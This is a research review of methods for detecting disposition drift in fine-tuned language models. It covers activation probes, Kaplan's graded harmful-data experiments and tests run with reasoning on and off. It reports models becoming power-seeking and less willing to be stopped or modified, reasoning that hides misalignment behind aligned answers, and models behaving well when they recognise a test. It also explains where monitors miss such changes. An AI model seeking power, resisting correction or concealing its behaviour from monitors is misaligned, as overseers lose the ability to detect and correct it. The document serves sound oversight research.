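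Both models have the same set of activations, but the activations correspond to different answers. Those for A and C point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so it cannot turn one arrangement into the other. A monitor who used "south" to detect answer C in the first model would detect answer B with it in the second.

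When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this kind, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the token vectors grew longer. The average correlation between the two sets of activations, which would be 1 if a linear map connected them, never exceeded 0.001. They also found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained in the same way. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The classifiers illustrate the mechanism, but they are not an example of the theorem because their output distributions were not close, even though they were about equally accurate.

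### When similar outputs do imply similar activations

If two models have exactly the same output distributions, a linear map connects their final activations, provided that the activations and the token vectors each span the whole space. Language models usually meet this condition because they have many more tokens than dimensions. But the linear map can include a rotation, so readings along a fixed trait direction could differ between the two models even though their outputs are identical.

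When two models' output distributions are close but not identical, the measure of closeness has to account for unlikely tokens. The four-token models disagree mainly about B and C when both are improbable, and KL divergence gives such tokens very little weight. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the typical difference between the models' token scores, after subtracting each model's average score. In the example, this logit distance is L√2, so it rises from 7.1 to 14.1 as the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that if the logit distance is small enough, the models' final activations are close to linearly related.

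KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ. With KL measured in nats,

(logit distance)² ≤ [4 (ln τ)² / τ] × KL

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 nats would then allow a squared logit distance of about 53,000, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Using Jensen-Shannon divergence instead does not remove the problem.

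Linear probes can fail on a model trained to imitate the outputs of another model on which they work. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network on pictures of birds, and a linear probe on its activations identified attributes such as crest colour with 92% accuracy. A student network trained to minimise its KL divergence from the teacher recognised species slightly better than the teacher did, but a probe on its activations identified the attributes only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Students trained to minimise logit distance or a close variant were almost as good at recognising species, and probes on their activations reached 72% to 75%.

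These results limit what a monitor can infer from outputs, but they do not show how often updates rearrange a language model's activations. The theorems cover only the last activation before the token scores, whereas trait readings usually come from earlier layers. The students also learned their representations from scratch, while a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so fine-tuning may do little to rearrange its representations.

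### Kaplan's graded doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan measured outputs and internal readings on the same two fine-tuned models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen and Llama with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. It used eleven shares from 0% to 100% for Qwen, and 0%, 75%, 90% and 100% for Llama. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so each model's 0% version is a matched benign fine-tune to compare its other versions against.

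Each version then answered three sets of questions:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task did not need.
- **Oversight:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would accept being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, each in one wording.

A larger Llama model classified the replies, and the score is the percentage it classified as aligned. Kaplan compared two versions' answers to the same question in the same wording. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, which made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large as it would be for independent replies. Kaplan therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

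For the null tests, every version answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. This happened in 1 of 40 comparisons on the oversight questions and in none on the harmful requests.

Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting at a 5% false alarm rate. It equals 2.8 standard errors. The minimum for self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. It was lowest for Qwen with reasoning on because that model gives aligned answers about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for random variation. For harmful requests, the minimum was between 11 and 23 points.

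The models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16%, and gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better classifier, though halving the minimum detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

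The table compares Qwen's fine-tuned versions with the 0% version. The internal reading uses the power-seeking direction from Nghiem and colleagues' method, and 100% is the distance between the 0% version and the fully harmful one.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest score, reasoning on | Self-interest score, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
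|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | 7% | 54% |

With 75% harmful data and reasoning on, the score fell by 1.2 points, a change too small to detect. The same weights scored 30.4 points lower than the 0% version when reasoning was off. A second judge, which rated replies from 1 to 7, also found no change with reasoning on, partly because 97% of the 0% version's replies already had the top rating.

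From the 90% interval, Kaplan concludes that any hidden change with reasoning on is at most about 3 points. That limit is a little too low, because the versions ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers. The figure of 30.4 is also uncertain, because two later experiments measured the same versions without reasoning and found falls of 20.9 and 22.9 points. Even a fall of 20.9 points is far larger than any change found with reasoning on.

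For Llama, the internal reading and the behaviour shifted in the same direction, which Kaplan describes as agreement, but the reading does not predict how large the change in behaviour will be. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while the self-interest score had fallen by 18.6 points, or 61% of its fall at 100% harmful data.

Kaplan took the internal readings at the end of neutral prompts with reasoning switched off, so they reflect the model's state before it has reasoned. The apparent contradiction in Qwen is therefore mainly a difference between the model with reasoning off and the same model with reasoning on. Activations recorded after the reasoning, just before the answer, might have matched the well-behaved answers, but Kaplan did not measure them.

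### How much reasoning is enough?

Kaplan varied the amount of reasoning by letting Qwen write up to a fixed number of tokens, cutting it off if necessary, and then making it answer. Each fall in the table is relative to the 0% version with the same token limit.

| Reasoning limit | Fall at 75% harmful data | Fall at 100% harmful data | Self-interest score of the 0% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 points | 39.8 points | 84.4% |
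| 256 tokens | 4.7 | 20.4 | 93.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 1.7 | 15.6 | 94.7% |
| 4,096 tokens | 4.4 | 16.9 | 96.7% |

At 75% harmful data, letting the model reason for up to 256 tokens removed almost four-fifths of the difference, even though the limit interrupted its reasoning in most runs. Some difference was still detectable with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In the main experiment with reasoning on, the limit was 8,000 tokens. If the model used them all without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In the first test, the fine-tuned versions ran out of tokens at least once on 30% to 40% of questions. Interrupted runs looked somewhat less aligned than completed ones, so discarding them may have hidden part of the change.

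Another experiment replaced the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either a row of dots or a repeated sentence. At 75% harmful data, the score fell by 22.9 points with nothing before the answer, by about 15 points with either filler, and by 4.7 points with 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning. The difference between filler and nothing was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, so the effect of filler is uncertain, but the model's own reasoning clearly reduced the drop more than filler did.

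Kaplan first tried filler with actual content, including a passage of reasoning about a trip to Kyoto. Most of the answers were about the trip, which made those results unusable.

### Why might reasoning hide the change?

The model may reason its way to a selfish answer and then write an acceptable one. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which 40% to 80% of a model's misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned final answer. In Qwen's 75% version, only 6 of 349 replies followed that pattern. In the fully harmful version, the opposite was more common, with 22 of 335 replies giving a misaligned answer after aligned reasoning. These counts are rough because the classifier had not been validated on reasoning, but they are little evidence of hidden intent.

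Kaplan considers three other explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Different modes.** The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. If so, even empty filler might push the model partly back towards the behaviour it learned for answering after reasoning.
- **Restored training.** Reasoning may give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. This fits the finding that the model's own reasoning works better than filler.
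- **A ceiling.** Reasoning raises every version's score, which leaves less room for differences between them.

The ceiling can explain only part of the effect. With reasoning off, the ratio of aligned to other answers fell by a factor of about 5.3, from 7.2 for the 0% version to 1.35 for the 75% version. If harmful training had reduced the ratio by the same factor with reasoning on, the score would have fallen from 96.6% to about 84%. That 12-point fall would be much smaller than the 30-point fall with reasoning off, but far larger than the 1.2 points that Kaplan found.

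Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation. If the training data changed how the model reasons, the difference between the two settings should shrink.

The size of the effect in other models is unknown. Kaplan tested one reasoning model and, for most doses, trained it only once. Chua and colleagues (2025) had trained a larger Qwen model on similar advice with reasoning off and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. That finding is consistent with Kaplan's result at the 100% dose. But they used only fully correct and fully harmful data, so it remains unclear whether the change is hidden in larger models at intermediate doses.

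One of Kaplan's negative results also needs a second test, with reasoning off. Putting 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified Qwen's prompt, as if it had written them, did not lower its self-interest score. But Qwen answered with reasoning on, the setting that hid the effects of fine-tuning.

### Does the internal reading respond to harm?

The internal reading detected a change that the ordinary test missed, but it also moved a great deal after harmless training. Kaplan found that fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as far as switching from correct to harmful answers did. If that switch adds 1 unit, a monitor who compared the fully harmful version with the unmodified model would see a shift of 3 units, 2 of which would also appear after fine-tuning on correct advice.

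Kaplan's ratio of 2 units to 3, or 67%, is close to the ratios in the trait-space study. Nghiem and colleagues found that safe sports stories moved their seven readings 65% as far as reckless ones in Qwen and 72% as far in Llama. The ratio varies by model, and their results for Mistral and Gemma imply only about 36% and 31%.

The correct-advice version was also somewhat harmful. With reasoning off, it refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the unmodified Qwen, and Llama's refusals fell by 19 points. Neither model became more self-interested. The power-seeking reading may therefore have partly reflected a real loss of caution, in which case its name is misleading. Kaplan made these comparisons after seeing the data, so they justify further investigation but do not establish this explanation.

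Training seeds add more uncertainty. The readings for two fully harmful versions of Qwen, trained on the same data with different seeds, differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking, 21% in corrigibility and 22% in confidence. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so an error bar based on prompts alone would be much too narrow. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual computation. Random seeds caused more than 80% of the instability in their verdicts.

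Much of the apparent conflict between *CANARY*'s benign controls and Kaplan's result comes from how the models were scored. Harmless training left *CANARY*'s score at chance level, with an AUROC of about 0.5, but Parekh compared these models with others fine-tuned on clean data. The result therefore means only that a legal persona or random tokens moved the score no further than clean fine-tuning did. Kaplan's "twice as far" is measured from the unmodified model. If Kaplan had also compared the correct-advice version only with other clean fine-tunes, it would probably have looked just as unremarkable. Parekh's persona data also made up at most 20% of the training set, which limits how much it could change the models.

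Differences in scoring cannot explain why CANARY detected 1% harmful data. At 7.5% harmful data, four of the five trait readings that Kaplan lists had moved by 6% or less of their full shift. Harmlessness had moved by 23%, but its full shift was the smallest, so its percentages are the least reliable. CANARY's filtered features may be more sensitive to harmful content than trait directions are, but the training methods also differed. Kaplan used LoRA, and CANARY was less accurate on models fine-tuned with a small LoRA adapter.

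The choice of model may also matter. Parekh ran the benign controls only on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In SmolLM2, the standard deviation of scores after clean fine-tuning was 578, compared with 0.59 in Qwen. Some of that gap may reflect larger activations, but the extra variation reduced CANARY's accuracy.

The trait-space study suggests that combining several features can make up for the poor specificity of distance alone. The monitor's predicted rate of misaligned answers after the safe stories was only 21% of the rate after the reckless ones in Llama, and 39% in Qwen. Kaplan reported each reading separately and did not use the regressor behind those predictions, so it is unknown whether the full monitor would have flagged the correct-advice version.

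Researchers could find out which differences matter by applying CANARY's score, with and without its filter, to Kaplan's graded models. They would need to report the results relative to both the unmodified model and the 0% version.

### Reading the combinations

If internal readings change but outputs don't, there are at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different check. The table also covers the other combinations.

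| Outputs | Internal reading | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change found | Changed | The behaviour appears only in an untested setting | Turn reasoning off, change the system prompt, or try other kinds of request |
| No change found | Changed | Training moved the reading without affecting the behaviour | Compare with a matched benign fine-tune and a second training seed |
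| No change found | Changed | The behavioural test is too small or close to its ceiling | Calculate the largest change it could have missed |
| Changed | No change found | The reading covers other traits, or the change arises in later layers | Read other layers and compare features |
| Changed | No change found | The cause lies outside the weights, such as a new system prompt | Run the same weights in a trusted copy of the service |
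| Changed | Changed | The update changed the behaviour, or it had two unrelated effects | Test the particular behaviour against a matched benign fine-tune |
| No change found | No change found | Nothing relevant changed, or neither measure covers the change | Try new prompts and other traits |

More than one explanation can apply at once. Turning reasoning off showed that the first explanation applied to Qwen's 75% version. The second also applied to part of the reading's movement from the unmodified model, since correct advice had moved the reading too.

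The untested setting can also be a real conversation. In a few of Anthropic's invented scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only after researchers suppressed features related to recognising tests.

A provider may test a model at one reasoning setting and later switch users to one it has not tested. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, and other operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Nothing indicates that Anthropic's change exposed misalignment, but Kaplan's results show why a safety test at one reasoning setting should not replace a test at another.

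### Kaplan's testing procedure

For an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own data, Kaplan recommends the following steps:

1. Fine-tune the model twice, with and without the questionable data, using the same amount of data and the same settings.
2. Write questions for each behaviour of concern, and make sure the model does not start near 0% or 100%.
3. Put the questions to both fine-tuned versions and the unmodified model. Run each of them twice on the same server.
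4. If the model can reason, test it with reasoning on and off, and record how much reasoning was allowed.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Report the null test and the minimum detectable drift, and state how large a change each negative result could have missed.
6. Keep every reply, so that a better judge can score it later.

Behaviours need separate scores because an average can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary test of seven behaviours, the overall score of Qwen's fully harmful version fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because their scores had changed most, then wrote new questions for them so that a chance result in the first set would not carry over into the main study.

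An outside auditor cannot carry out the first step on a provider's update, because it requires the training data. But the auditor can repeat the tests with reasoning on and off if the service allows it. In Kaplan's experiments, this revealed much of what the internal readings showed.

### Do a judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that a judge does not have to be more capable than the model it scores. The judge has to be capable enough to rate the behaviour, but errors that are the same before and after an update cancel in the comparison.

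Constant errors do not create a false change, but they can make a real one look smaller. If a judge catches a share t of misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share a of aligned ones, the formula for a probe's flag rate gives

measured change = (t − a) × true change

Kaplan's classifier for medical advice flagged 77% of known harmful answers and none of the correct ones. With reasoning off, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 25% when half the data was harmful to 54% when all of it was, a difference of 29 points. If the classifier performed equally well on the model's own answers, the true difference was about 38 points.

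The argument also fails if the update changes the judge's error rate, for example by making misaligned answers more polite and so harder for the judge to recognise. The null test cannot detect this because both of its samples have the same style.

Some of Kaplan's results depended on how the classifier handled unclear replies. It assigned a category even to replies based on a misreading of the question. Excluding these replies reduced Qwen's fall at 75% harmful data, with reasoning off, from 30.4 to 27.5 points, so the main finding held. However, a 5-point improvement in the version with 0% harmful data over the unmodified model was no longer statistically significant.

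Kaplan names two exceptions to the argument. First, a judge cannot detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots or in a behaviour that no question covers. Second, a model that recognises a test can behave well for any judge, however capable.

Two judges rated Kaplan's questions at about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not show smaller changes than the others. The unmodified model with harmful examples in its prompt mentioned being tested more often than any other version, on 75% of questions, and its score did not change. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the results, but none of these models had been trained to conceal anything. Kaplan suggests using internal readings and questions drawn unpredictably from real use to guard against a model that does conceal its behaviour, but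 the study tested neither against such a model.
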